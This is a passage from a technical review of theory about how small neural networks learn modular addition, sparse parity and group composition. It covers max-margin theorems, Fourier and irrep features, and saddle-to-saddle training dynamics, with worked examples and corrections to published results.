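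To settle the sizes, let z(j) = |û(j)|² + |v̂(j)|² + |ŵ(j)|². For a neuron of norm 1, Plancherel's theorem limits the total of z(j) over the positive frequencies to p/2. The product of the three sizes at frequency j is at most (z(j)/3)^(3/2), with equality only when they are equal. Because the exponent 3/2 is greater than 1, the sum of these terms is largest when a single frequency has the entire p/2. Each of the three sizes is then √(p/6), and the inverse transform gives cosine waves with amplitude √(2/(3p)). The value of the objective is

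(4 / ((p − 1)p²)) (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)),

which is the γ* of the theorem. All frequencies reach it equally.

### Combining the neurons

To cancel the unwanted terms of single-frequency neurons, Morwani and colleagues expand cos(α + β − γ), where α = 2πζa/p, β = 2πζb/p and γ = 2πζc/p, into four products of three sines or cosines. Two neurons produce each product, as in

(cos α + cos β)² cos γ − (cos α − cos β)² cos γ = 4 cos α cos β cos γ.

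That makes eight neurons for each frequency and 4(p − 1) in total, all with the best form and the same norm.

Adding the cosines of all (p − 1)/2 frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the correct answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. The published proof gives 0 for the wrong answers, but the margin in the theorem requires −1/2. All wrong answers tie, and the correct answer leads by the same amount on every input pair, which completes the certificate.

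It also implies that a maximum-margin network must have at least one neuron for every frequency. In such a network, the score of c must be some function of a and b alone, plus γ* if c = a + b. The Fourier transform of the γ* term, taken over a, b and c together, is nonzero at every frequency, and a neuron with frequency ζ can contribute to it only at ζ. The calculation also shows that the sum of cubed neuron norms must be the same for every frequency, which the theorem does not state.

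We can also calculate how much margin a network loses by using fewer frequencies. Let μ_ζ be frequency ζ's share of the total of the cubed norms, and suppose that the unwanted terms cancel. The lead over an answer that is off by δ is then proportional to

Σ μ_ζ (1 − cos(2πζδ/p)).

The average of this over the wrong answers is p/(p − 1) for any choice of shares. Concentrating on a few frequencies increases the lead over some wrong answers and reduces it over others, and the margin depends on the smallest lead. For p = 113, a quadratic network with one frequency reaches 0.15% of the maximum. With equal shares for the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer, it would reach about 48%, and its smallest lead would be over the wrong answers that differ from the correct one by 16. The transformer's own margin may compare differently because it has a different architecture.

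Although the theorem is stated for primes, its proof only uses that p is odd. For even p, the frequency p/2, whose cosine alternates between 1 and −1, makes a better single neuron than any other frequency. With equal weights on the wrong answers, all the best neurons would have this frequency, and a network made of them would give every even answer the same score.

### A solution without waves

Morwani and colleagues also construct a network that memorizes the table. It has two neurons for each pair (a, b). In the first, u, v and w are nonzero only at positions a, b and a + b respectively, and the second reverses the signs of v and w. Together they add a fixed amount to the output for that pair's correct answer and leave the outputs for every other pair unchanged. Each weight vector has a single nonzero entry, so its squared length is spread evenly over all frequencies.

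This network answers every pair correctly, but Morwani and colleagues say that its margin is lower than the maximum, without giving a figure. Its margin is largest when the three vectors of each neuron have equal length, and is then 2/(3√3 p²). For p = 71 that is about 0.000076, a sixth of the maximum, and the network needs 10,082 neurons to reach even this lower margin. The ratio of the maximum to this margin grows roughly in proportion to √p. A wave neuron contributes to the correct answer on average over all p² pairs, while a memorizing neuron's weights help with only one pair.

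### Trained networks with quadratic and ReLU neurons

To test the theorem, Morwani and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 by gradient descent for 40,000 steps. The loss was cross-entropy plus an L_{2,3} penalty with coefficient 10⁻⁴. They doubled the learning rate ten times during the first 10,000 steps, raising it from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradient becomes exponentially small as the loss falls. Lyu and Li had found the same difficulty with image classifiers. After 10,000 passes through a set of handwritten digits, the normalized margin of their network was about 0.00018 with a fixed learning rate and 0.0012 with one that increased as the loss fell.

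The normalized margin of the quadratic network approached the predicted 0.00046. In nearly every neuron, almost all of the power of the input weights was in one frequency, whereas at the start the share held by the strongest frequency had varied widely between neurons. All 35 frequencies were present, and the neurons were divided almost evenly among them.

This agreement is stronger evidence than the waves alone, because the theorem predicts a number and the network approached it. The general theory does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the global maximum here, but in the experiment it came close for one modulus, with the norm that the proof requires.

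Morwani and colleagues also trained a network with ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and used the ordinary L_2 penalty. The theorem covers neither choice. The neurons again spread almost evenly over the frequencies. The strongest frequency typically had about 0.9 of a neuron's power, so the prediction of one frequency per neuron still held approximately.

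### Gromov's explicit weights

Ten months before the margin theorem, Gromov (2023) gave weights of this form for a quadratic network in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. Neuron k has frequency k, and its three weight vectors are cosines with random phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The wanted terms add up across the N neurons, while the unwanted terms have random phases, so their sum grows only like √N. Gromov calls this mechanism interference. The network is therefore approximate at small widths and becomes more accurate as N grows.

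Morwani and colleagues' proof uses eight neurons per frequency, with phases that make the cancellation exact. Other choices of phase also cancel exactly, and seven neurons per frequency are enough if φ₁ = 2πs/7 and φ₂ = 6πs/7 for s = 0 to 6. For p = 71 this gives a maximum-margin network with 245 neurons, so the theorem's width of 280 is sufficient but not necessary.

The same formula covers tasks of the form f₁(n) + f₂(m) modulo p, such as n² + m², by replacing n and m inside the cosines with f₁(n) and f₂(m). For an invertible function of such a sum, the output weights also change. If the function is not invertible, the formula partly fails. For (n + m)², it gets about half of the answers right, because a nonzero square has two square roots modulo p.

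Gromov then trained networks on part of the table and found similar weights. The combination φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, more tightly with the optimizer AdamW than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula did with random phases, which suggests that training adjusts the phases to cancel the unwanted terms better than random phases do.

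Gromov's plain gradient descent runs used squared error and no regularization. Squared error pulls the scores towards fixed targets, so nothing drives the weights to keep growing, and neither the theorem of Wei and colleagues nor that of Lyu and Li applies. Margin maximization explains why cross-entropy training with a small penalty should favour single-frequency neurons. Since these neurons also appear with squared error, they must have another cause there, which the theorems on gradient dynamics may explain.

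### Sums of more than two numbers

The certificate argument extends to sums of k numbers modulo an odd p if each neuron raises the sum of its k inputs to the power k. Scores then grow with the power k + 1 of the weights, so the matching norm is L_{2,k+1}. The single-neuron objective becomes a sum over frequencies of products of k + 1 Fourier coefficients, and it is again largest when one frequency has everything. The resulting maximum margin is

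2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) (p − 1) p^((k−1)/2)),

which for k = 2 is the value in Theorem 7.

The construction needs many neurons because of the cancellation. Expanding the cosine of a sum of k angles minus the angle of c gives 2^k products, and producing each one exactly takes 2^(k−1) neurons. With (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the construction needs 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, and each additional input multiplies this number by four. Adding four numbers modulo 11 takes 640 neurons.

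*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports an experiment on this case. A two-layer network with 5,000 neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 11 from half of the 14,641 possible inputs, and its neurons became periodic, much like those of an explicit solution. Training used strong weight decay and, as in Gromov's experiments, squared error, so margin maximization does not explain this result either.

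## Margin maximization for sparse parity and for permutation groups

Morwani and colleagues also apply the certificate method to two other tasks for a network: finding the parity of a few bits in a longer string, and composing elements of a non-commutative group such as S_3.

### The parity of k bits

The input is a string x of n bits, each written as 1 or −1. A set S of k positions is relevant, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions. It is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. This is the (n, k)-sparse parity problem. The network computes

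f(x) = Σ (u · x)^k w,

summed over its neurons. Each neuron has n input weights u and two output weights w, one for each label. The matching norm is L_{2,k+1}, as for sums of k numbers.

Theorem 8 states that, with at least 2^(k−1) neurons, the largest margin at norm 1 is

γ* = k! √(2 (k + 1)^−(k+1)).

In every network that reaches it, each nonzero neuron has these properties:

- Its input weights are zero on the irrelevant bits and have the same absolute value on all k relevant bits.
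- Its output weights are a multiple of (1, −1), and the length of w equals that absolute value.
- The output weight for label 1 is positive if the product of the k relevant input weights is positive, and negative if the product is negative.

Neither the margin nor the width depends on n.

To see why, write w = β(1, −1)/√2. (Any part of w along (1, 1) raises both scores equally and cancels.) The neuron's average lead for the correct label, over all 2^n strings, is √2 β times the average of (u · x)^k multiplied by the relevant bits. A product of bits averages to zero unless every bit in it occurs an even number of times. The only terms of (u · x)^k that survive contain each relevant bit exactly once, and there are k! of them. The average lead is therefore

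√2 k! β Π u_j, with the product over j in S.

This product has k + 1 factors, whose squares sum to at most 1. It is largest when every factor has absolute value 1/√(k + 1) and the product is positive, which is the sign rule. A weight on an irrelevant bit would use up norm without increasing the product.

If a string's relevant bits have the same signs as the neuron's weights, |u · x| is as large as it can be, and the label is the product of those signs. The sign rule makes the neuron raise the score of that label.

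For the (10, 4) problem, a neuron with norm 1 has relevant weights of ±1/√5. In units of √(2/5⁵), its output for the correct label exceeds its output for the wrong one by 256 if the string matches all or none of the neuron's four signs, by −16 if it matches one or three, and by 0 if it matches two. One neuron therefore gives wrong answers on half of the strings. Eight neurons correct this, one for each pair of opposite sign patterns, since opposite patterns compute the same function. On every string, one neuron contributes 256, four contribute −16 and three contribute nothing. The average is 24, which is 4!, so the margin is 24√(2/5⁵) ≈ 0.61.

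Fewer neurons cannot reach this margin, though the theorem doesn't say so. A Fourier transform over the relevant bits shows that the lead is equal on all strings only if the (k + 1)-th powers of the neuron norms add up to the same total for each of the 2^(k−1) patterns.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 40 neurons on the (10, 4) sparse parity problem for 30,000 steps of gradient descent, with an L_{2,5} penalty of 10⁻³. The network's normalized margin approached the predicted value, and its largest neurons had the predicted form.

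### Parity as a character

Bit strings of length n form a group of 2^n elements under entrywise multiplication. Its irreps are all one-dimensional and real, and they are exactly the parities, one for each subset of the n positions. The label in the parity problem is therefore a character of this group.

A neuron's weights mark which input bits to multiply. The n input bits are the simplest non-trivial characters of this group, and the activation x^k multiplies k of them together. The weights are not characters, because a character has 2^n values, or 1,024 for n = 10, and a neuron has only n input weights. The features derived in Theorem 8 thus fit the task's algebra, but the irreps do not appear in the weights.

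Parities would appear in the weights if the network had to multiply two strings, each given as a one-hot vector of length 2^n. Theorem 9, described below, covers this task and implies that each neuron's three weight vectors are multiples of the same parity and that all 2^n − 1 non-trivial parities occur.

### What researchers have proved about training on parity

Theorem 8 identifies the best weights for the complete set of strings, but most work on training studies how many random strings a network needs to find S. Finding S is hard because different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess with one wrong position has no correlation with the label, just like a guess with every position wrong. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, note that about k log n strings contain enough information to identify S, but that any method relying on noisy averages over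 the data needs on the order of n^k such averages.

They also show how gradient descent can find the relevant bits. For a ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, the gradient for the weight on a relevant bit is a Fourier coefficient of the majority function (which outputs the more common bit) at a set of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, it is a coefficient at a set of k + 1 bits, which is smaller. The gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so averaging the gradient over roughly n^(k−1) strings reveals the relevant bits.

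From this, Barak and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network reaches any desired loss for even k. The width is roughly 2^k and the batch size roughly n^k, and the proof requires the hinge loss and a special choice of ±1 starting weights. The theorem bounds the loss but doesn't determine the final weights. In experiments with up to 30 bits and k up to 4, networks with many different activation functions, including x^k, learned the task in at least a fifth of the trials at some learning rate. For most architectures the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly, but in x^k networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons it fell steadily from the start.

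*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies k = 2 with more ordinary training. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers of a ReLU network with the logistic loss, and the loss becomes small after about n strings, up to logarithmic factors. The proof splits each neuron's weights into a signal part and a remainder. In the signal part, the weights on the two relevant bits have equal size, and their relative sign matches the output weight. A maximum-margin network would have only the signal part. Glasgow proves that the signal dominates the remainder enough to make the loss low, but does not prove that the remainder vanishes.

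The result closest to Theorem 8 is in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024). They use the same activation, x^k, and prove that training approaches a network with equal weights on the relevant bits, zeros elsewhere, and the sign rule of Theorem 8. The hidden weights start at ±1, the output weights stay fixed at ±1, and each update uses the sign of the gradient plus weight decay. Averaged over all strings, the gradient is zero for every irrelevant bit. For a relevant bit, it is k! times the output weight times the product of the other relevant weights, which is the derivative of the product that Morwani and colleagues maximize.

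In neurons that satisfy the sign rule at the start, the gradient exactly offsets the decay of the relevant weights, so those weights stay at ±1. All other weights shrink below n^−(k+1). This takes about n^(k−1) strings, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that training can end very near the maximum-margin form, but the relevant weights have equal sizes because they start equal and the sign updates keep them equal, not because of margin maximization.

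The width in Theorem 8 may also differ from the width that learning requires. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, point out that a tanh network needs only about k neurons to represent a known parity. They consider learners that observe gradients with errors of up to τ and cannot change their input weights while every observed gradient is zero. To find an unknown parity, such a learner needs an "effective width" of about n^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors. This is the number of independent directions that the neurons' outputs span after all weights are replaced by their absolute values. If the errors come from averaging over N new strings, then τ² is about 1/N, so the effective width times N must be about n^(k−1). A narrow network can still learn, but it needs more data. With the complete set of strings, the gradient is exact and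 this obstacle disappears.

Theorem 8 also sets no limit on k. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the expected size of the gradient is at most e^(−k/9) once k is large enough, so gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow when the parity is very long.

### Groups whose irreps are all real

Theorem 9 applies to group composition with the quadratic network, for groups whose irreps can all be written with real matrices. These include every S_n but not Z_p for odd p, so the modular addition theorem is not a special case of it.

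The statement uses conjugacy classes. The class of g is the set of all elements hgh⁻¹, and a character has the same value on a whole class. S_3 has three classes: the identity, the three swaps (s, rs and r²s) and the two rotations. In the formulas below, every sum runs over the non-trivial irreps. The theorem has two conditions:

- The network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons.
- For every class C other than the identity, Σ d^(3/2) χ(C) is negative.

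The largest margin at L_{2,3} norm 1 is then

γ* = 2 / (3 √(3|G|) Σ d^(5/2)).

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron's three weight vectors lie in a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep occurs in at least one neuron.

We can check S_3 by hand. Its non-trivial irreps are the sign irrep, with d = 1, and the standard irrep, with d = 2. The rows of the table sort the candidate answers c by the class of abc⁻¹:

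| Class of abc⁻¹ | Answers | χ, sign | χ, standard | Σ d^(3/2) χ | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Swaps | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.150 |
| Rotations | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 | 0.275 |

Both sums are negative, so the theorem applies. The required width is 2(1 + 8) = 18, and the margin is 2/(3√18 · 6.66) ≈ 0.024.

### Why the wrong answers need unequal weights

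The last column of the table contains the wrong answers' weights in the class-weighted margin. Equal weights were enough for modular addition, but in S_3 they would select only sign neurons. A neuron's best class-weighted margin is proportional to

(1/√d) (1 − weighted average of χ(C)/d over the wrong answers).

If all five wrong answers have weight 1/5, the bracket is 1.2 for both irreps, so the value is 1.2 for the sign irrep and 0.85 for the standard irrep. But sign neurons cannot distinguish the correct answer from the two answers in the "rotations" row.

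The proof therefore gives more weight to those two answers and less to the three in the "swaps" row, which sign neurons do separate from the correct one. With the weights in the table, both irreps have the value 0.90. For a general group, the weight of each wrong answer in class C is

−Σ d^(3/2) χ(C) / Σ d^(5/2).

(The lemma in the paper omits the minus sign.) A weighted average cannot have negative weights, which explains the theorem's condition on characters.

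The last step is to build a network that gives every wrong answer the same score. For orthogonal matrices, χ(abc⁻¹) is the sum of the d³ products ρ_ij(a) ρ_jk(b) ρ_ik(c). Two neurons can produce each product, so the network has width 2 Σ d³. If it adds the characters of all non-trivial irreps, each multiplied by its dimension d, the correct answer scores |G| − 1 and every wrong answer scores −1. In S_3, for example, the correct answer scores 1 + 4 = 5, and a wrong answer scores −1 + 0 = −1 if abc⁻¹ is a swap and 1 − 2 = −1 if it is a rotation.

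The tie also determines how a maximum-margin network's norm is distributed across irreps. Each irrep's share of the sum of cubed neuron norms is proportional to d^(5/2), where d is its dimension, so in S_3 the sign irrep has 15% and the standard irrep has 85%.

### Where the condition fails

S_4 and S_5 also satisfy the condition. The non-trivial irreps of S_5 have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, so the theorem requires 2(1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216) = 1,190 neurons. The condition barely holds for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle, where the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.7 ≈ −0.3.

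It fails at S_6, for permutations that move five objects in a cycle and fix the sixth. On these permutations, the sign irrep has character 1, the two irreps of dimension 9 have character −1, and the irrep of dimension 16 has character 1. All other non-trivial irreps have character 0. The sum is 1 − 2 · 27 + 64 = 11, so the weights that would make all irreps tie are negative for these answers.

For such groups, Morwani and colleagues give a weaker result. They select some of the irreps and an equal number of classes, then solve two sets of linear equations. One finds weights for the selected classes that make the selected irreps tie in value, and the other finds shares for the selected irreps that make the selected classes tie in score. The resulting network has the largest margin if no weight or share is negative, no other irrep has a higher value, and no other class has a higher score. Each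 neuron still has a single irrep, but only the selected irreps occur, and some wrong answers may score lower than others.

They do not prove that a suitable selection always exists, but von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games guarantees suitable weights and shares. So for any group with real irreps, each neuron in a maximum-margin network uses a single irrep. For S_6, such a network must lack at least one non-trivial irrep, because all of them could occur only if they all tied, and they do not. A missing irrep in a trained S_6 network would therefore not by itself be evidence against margin maximization.

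### Trained networks on S_3, S_4 and S_5

Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks with an L_{2,3} penalty on three permutation groups, all of which satisfy the condition. The table compares the sizes of these networks with the theorem's requirements:

| Group | Input pairs | Width required | Largest margin | Neurons trained | Penalty | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_3 | 36 | 18 | 0.024 | 30 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 |
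| S_4 | 576 | 126 | 0.0021 | 200 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 |
| S_5 | 14,400 | 1,190 | 0.00013 | 2,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 |

The experiments on S_3 and S_4 used gradient descent, and those on S_5 used batches of 1,000 pairs. As in the modular addition experiments, the learning rate was doubled repeatedly, and it reached 1,638.4 for S_3 and S_4.

In all three cases the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron's weights started out spread over the irreps and ended up concentrated in one. Higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons, as in Morwani and colleagues' construction, which uses 2d³ neurons for an irrep of dimension d.

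The neuron counts are weaker evidence for margin maximization than the margins are. The theorem determines how the cubed norms are divided, but many different neuron counts are compatible with that division. Random starting weights also favour higher-dimensional irreps, so training could produce the same ordering without maximizing the margin.

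## Small initialization: representations learned one at a time

Gromov's networks learned cosine waves when trained with squared error and no penalty on the weights, a setting the margin theorems do not cover. Other results follow the weights from the start of training and assume that they begin very close to zero. The loss then often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sharp drops. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, so researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Alternating Gradient Flows* describes a procedure that predicts which feature the network gains at each drop, and applies it to modular addition. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues extend the procedure to products of k elements in any finite group.

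### Dormant and active neurons

The procedure concerns two-layer networks trained with squared error. A neuron is dormant while its weights are close to zero, and active once they are not. Neurons influence one another only through the residual, which is the target minus the network's output. Dormant neurons add almost nothing to the output, so the residual hardly changes while they are small, and each one moves as if the other dormant neurons did not exist. Gradient flow makes it climb its utility,

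U(θ) = average over all inputs of ⟨the neuron's output, the residual⟩.

For a quadratic neuron, U is a cubic function of the weights. Let n be the norm of the weights and θ̄ their direction. With a learning rate of 1, gradient flow becomes

dn/dt = 3n² U(θ̄) and dθ̄/dt = n × (the uphill slope of U along the unit sphere at θ̄).

If the utility stays constant, 1/n falls at the steady rate 3U. A neuron that starts with norm 0.001 takes about 90% of its waiting time to reach 0.01 and only the last 1% to grow from 0.1 to 1, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

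The procedure repeats two steps:

1. All dormant neurons climb their utility until one of them reaches norm 1 and becomes active.
2. The active neurons jointly minimize the loss until they settle. This changes the residual, and with it the utility of the neurons that are still dormant.

The process stops when no dormant neurons are left or the loss is at a local minimum. An active neuron can become dormant again if the second step brings its weights back to zero.

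*Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that the procedure matches gradient flow as the initialization shrinks to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear model is the product of two weights. For other architectures, the match is approximate and supported by simulations. In fully connected linear networks, the procedure learns the singular directions of the data one at a time, and in a simplified linear transformer it learns principal components.

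Quadratic neurons also differ from linear ones in their timing. In a linear network, a dormant neuron aligns with its best direction in much less time than it needs to grow. For a quadratic neuron, smaller starting weights slow alignment and growth by the same factor. The neuron can still align before it activates, because its norm has to double many times, but the first few doublings take up most of the time before activation. Its activation time therefore depends on its starting direction, and the published formulas for it give only lower bounds.

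### Modular addition with a template vector

One-hot inputs treat all frequencies alike. To give the frequencies different strengths, *Alternating Gradient Flows* uses a fixed template vector x with p entries that sum to zero, and encodes the number a as x shifted by a places. The network receives the encodings of a and b and must output the encoding of a + b. A template with a single 1, minus its mean, gives the usual one-hot encoding.

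At the start of training, the utility of a neuron is the three-way sum that Schur's lemma splits by frequency, except that the term for frequency k is now multiplied by |x̂(k)|³. Theorem 5.1 gives the best neuron of norm 1. Its vectors u, v and w are cosine waves with the frequency ξ at which |x̂| is largest, their phases satisfy s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x (where s_x is the phase of x̂(ξ)), and its utility is

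√(2/27) |x̂(ξ)|³ / p^(3/2).

For one-hot inputs, |x̂(ξ)| = 1 and this value is (p − 1)/p times the maximum margin in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues. The two numbers match up to this factor because both measure how far a neuron raises the correct answer above the average. The same kind of neuron is therefore best at the start of training with squared error and at the end of training with cross-entropy and a small penalty. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) makes a similar connection for networks with a softmax output. When the weights are small, the predicted probabilities are nearly uniform, and approximating the cross-entropy loss to first order gives the objective used in the margin argument.

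Theorem 5.1 also states, incorrectly, that U has no other local maxima. If a neuron lies entirely in a weaker frequency, moving a small fraction ε of its squared length to the strongest frequency loses utility in proportion to ε and gains utility only in proportion to ε^(3/2), so the neuron's utility falls when ε is small. Every frequency present in x therefore has its own local maximum, and a dormant neuron may converge to a lower one. The predicted order in which frequencies are learned then depends on how fast the neurons grow. A neuron at the maximum for frequency k grows at a rate proportional to |x̂(k)|³, so halving the coefficient makes its growth eight times slower.

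### How a group of neurons learns one frequency

Even with the best amplitude, a single cosine neuron removes only a ninth of the loss that belongs to its frequency, because its output also contains unwanted terms that other neurons have to cancel. *Alternating Gradient Flows* therefore assumes that N neurons with the same frequency activate together, although its own procedure activates one neuron at a time.

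Under this assumption, Theorem 5.2 gives the lowest loss that the group can reach. Learning frequency ξ removes |x̂(ξ)|²/p from the loss, and six neurons are enough because suitable phases cancel all the unwanted terms. The network then outputs exactly the part of the target at frequency ξ. The term for ξ disappears from the utility of the remaining dormant neurons, which go on to the next strongest frequency. A width of 3p is enough to learn all the frequencies.

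The experiment used p = 20 and 18 neurons. The template was the sum of three cosine waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25. According to the formula, the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to 0. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and its power spectrum over time closely followed a numerical run of the procedure from the same starting weights.

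The theory also needs the active neurons to keep their frequency while they minimize the loss. *Alternating Gradient Flows* presents this as a theorem, arguing that all terms that would pull a neuron towards another frequency average to zero. However, one of these terms does not average to zero. Squaring a wave of frequency ξ produces a wave of frequency 2ξ, and the gradient for u multiplies it by another wave of frequency ξ, which gives 3ξ. If x contains that frequency, this term pulls the neurons towards it until their squared terms cancel. In the example above, the neurons with frequency 1 could pick up some of frequency 3. Marchetti and colleagues assume the alignment instead of deriving it.

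### Products of k elements: the ranking formula

In the sequential task, the network receives k group elements and must output the encoding of their product g₁g₂…g_k. The template x now has one entry for each group element, and the encoding x_g of g is the permuted copy whose entry at h is x(gh). Each neuron computes

w σ(⟨u₁, x_g₁⟩ + … + ⟨u_k, x_g_k⟩),

where σ is a polynomial of degree k with leading coefficient 1 and σ(0) = 0. For k = 2 we can take the square. The template must meet three conditions:

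- Its entries sum to zero.
- Each Fourier coefficient x̂(ρ) is either an invertible matrix or zero.
- No two irreps have the same score, as defined below, unless they are conjugates of each other.

Almost every template meets the last two conditions.

Theorem 4.1 describes a new neuron of norm 1 when the network has already learned some of the irreps. Its utility is largest when all its weight vectors lie in a single irrep (together with its conjugate), the one with the highest score among those not yet learned:

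score(ρ) = ‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C d)^((k−1)/2).

Here ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. As before, d is the dimension, and C is 1 for irreps that real matrices can realize and 2 for the others.

The proof expands the polynomial σ. Any term that lacks one of the k inputs vanishes, because averaging the target over the missing element gives zero, so only the product of all k inputs remains. Repeated convolution turns this product into a trace, for each irrep, of k + 1 weight matrices, each multiplied by a factor x̂(ρ). These factors give the numerator of the score, and the denominator comes from the penalty 1/√(C d) in Schur's lemma, raised to the power k − 1. Since the trace contains at least three weight matrices, splitting the weights over several irreps lowers the utility.

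For example, a template on S_3 could have coefficient 1 at the sign irrep and 1.2 times the identity matrix at the two-dimensional standard irrep. The inverse Fourier transform then gives x = 0.967 at the identity, −0.233 at the two rotations and −0.167 at the three reflections. The sign irrep's score is 1 for every k, and the standard irrep's score is 1.2^(k+1)/2^((k−1)/2). If the template is instead a centred one-hot vector, whose coefficients all have norm 1, the standard irrep's score is 1/2^((k−1)/2).

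| k | Sign | Standard, norm 1.2 | First with norm 1.2 | Standard, one-hot | First with one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.22 | standard | 0.71 | sign |
| 3 | 1 | 1.04 | standard | 0.50 | sign |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | sign | 0.35 | sign |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | sign | 0.25 | sign |

With norm 1.2, the order changes between k = 3 and k = 4, although the encoding of the elements stays the same. Each additional element multiplies the standard irrep's score by 1.2/√2 ≈ 0.85. If the norm were √2 or more, the standard irrep would come first for every length. Marchetti and colleagues note that irreps of similar strength tend to be learned at the same time, and the two scores are close at k = 3, so the loss curve might not have a visible plateau between them.

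### The loss removed by each irrep

Theorem 4.3 assumes that enough neurons lie in the irrep ρ and stay there. Their lowest loss is then below the starting loss by

C d ‖x̂(ρ)‖_F² / (2|G|),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. At this minimum, the terms that lack an input cancel across the group, and the network outputs exactly the part of the target in ρ and its conjugate. Output vectors from different irreps are orthogonal, so later groups of neurons don't disturb what earlier ones have learned.

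In the S_3 example with norm 1.2, the loss starts at 0.563. Learning the sign irrep removes 0.083 and learning the standard irrep removes 0.480. For k = 4, the network is predicted to learn the sign irrep first, even though it accounts for only 15% of the loss. The size of each drop depends on all the entries of the coefficient but not on k, while the order of the drops depends on the largest stretch, the dimension and k.

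### Exponential width

To cancel the unwanted terms, neurons have to combine into units that output a pure product of their k inputs. For k = 3 and σ(z) = z³, four neurons do this:

24 z₁z₂z₃ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)³ − (z₁ + z₂ − z₃)³ − (z₁ − z₂ + z₃)³ + (z₁ − z₂ − z₃)³.

In general 2^k neurons are enough for one product, or 2^(k−1) if σ(z) = z^k. An irrep of dimension d requires d^(k+1) products, one for each way of choosing the row and column indices in a product of matrices, and Marchetti and colleagues use k + 1 copies of them with different phases to cancel further terms that arise for complex irreps. This gives a sufficient width of

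(k + 1) 2^k Σ d^(k+1),

where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps and counts each conjugate pair once. For addition modulo p with σ(z) = z^k, the width is (k + 1) 2^(k−1) ⌊p/2⌋. Adding four numbers modulo 11 takes 200 neurons, compared with 640 in the earlier construction by Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*. For k = 2, it gives the six neurons per frequency from before.

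For S_3 and k = 2, the general formula gives 108 neurons, but 18 are enough because both non-trivial irreps are real and the activation is a pure square.

Marchetti and colleagues call the exponential factor optimal in general, relying on a theorem from algebra that z₁z₂…z_k is not a sum of fewer than 2^(k−1) k-th powers of linear expressions. The minimum number of neurons needed to compute the product exactly with σ(z) = z^k is therefore 2^(k−1) when the inputs are free variables. But a network only has to be right on finitely many sequences, and other polynomial activations may need fewer neurons. For products of four elements of Z_2, let σ(z) = z⁴ − 16z² and encode each element as a sign, 1 or −1. The sum of the four signs is 0 or ±4 if the answer is 0, and ±2 if it is 1, so σ of the sum is 0 in the first case and −48 in the second. One neuron can therefore compute the answer up to a constant,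 and a second neuron, which reads only one sign, can supply the constant. These two neurons solve the task exactly, whereas the theorem requires eight for a fourth-power activation.

### What the theorems leave to assumption

Marchetti and colleagues prove where the utility is highest and what the best aligned neurons compute. To predict training from these results, they assume that the alternating procedure describes gradient flow, that a whole group of neurons activates at the same time, and that its members stay in their irrep while they reduce the loss. They partly prove the last assumption by showing that the part of the loss that involves only the products of all k inputs never pulls a neuron out of its irrep. The remaining terms can do so until they cancel, as the frequency 3ξ did above.

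They also alter gradient flow by giving each neuron its own learning rate, proportional to ‖θ‖^(1−k) log(1/α), where α is the scale of the starting weights. With this rate, a dormant neuron settles into a direction almost at once and then grows exponentially, at a speed proportional to its utility. The neuron that has reached the highest utility peak activates first. In a wide network, some neuron probably starts close enough to the highest peak overall to reach it, and the order then follows the ranking formula. Ordinary training uses the same learning rate for every neuron, so a neuron with larger starting weights or a better starting direction can activate first even if its peak is lower.

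The condition that no scores tie excludes the most studied case, one-hot inputs on Z_p with p odd. There, every nonzero frequency has coefficient norm 1, d = 1 and C = 2, so all the scores are equal and the theory predicts no order. The condition also excludes one-hot inputs on S_4, because that group's two three-dimensional irreps tie. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* treats ordinary modular addition from small starting weights, but according to Marchetti and colleagues it covers only the first frequency learned. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive approximately separate dynamics for each frequency from conditional statistics of the training data.

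### Loss curves and order

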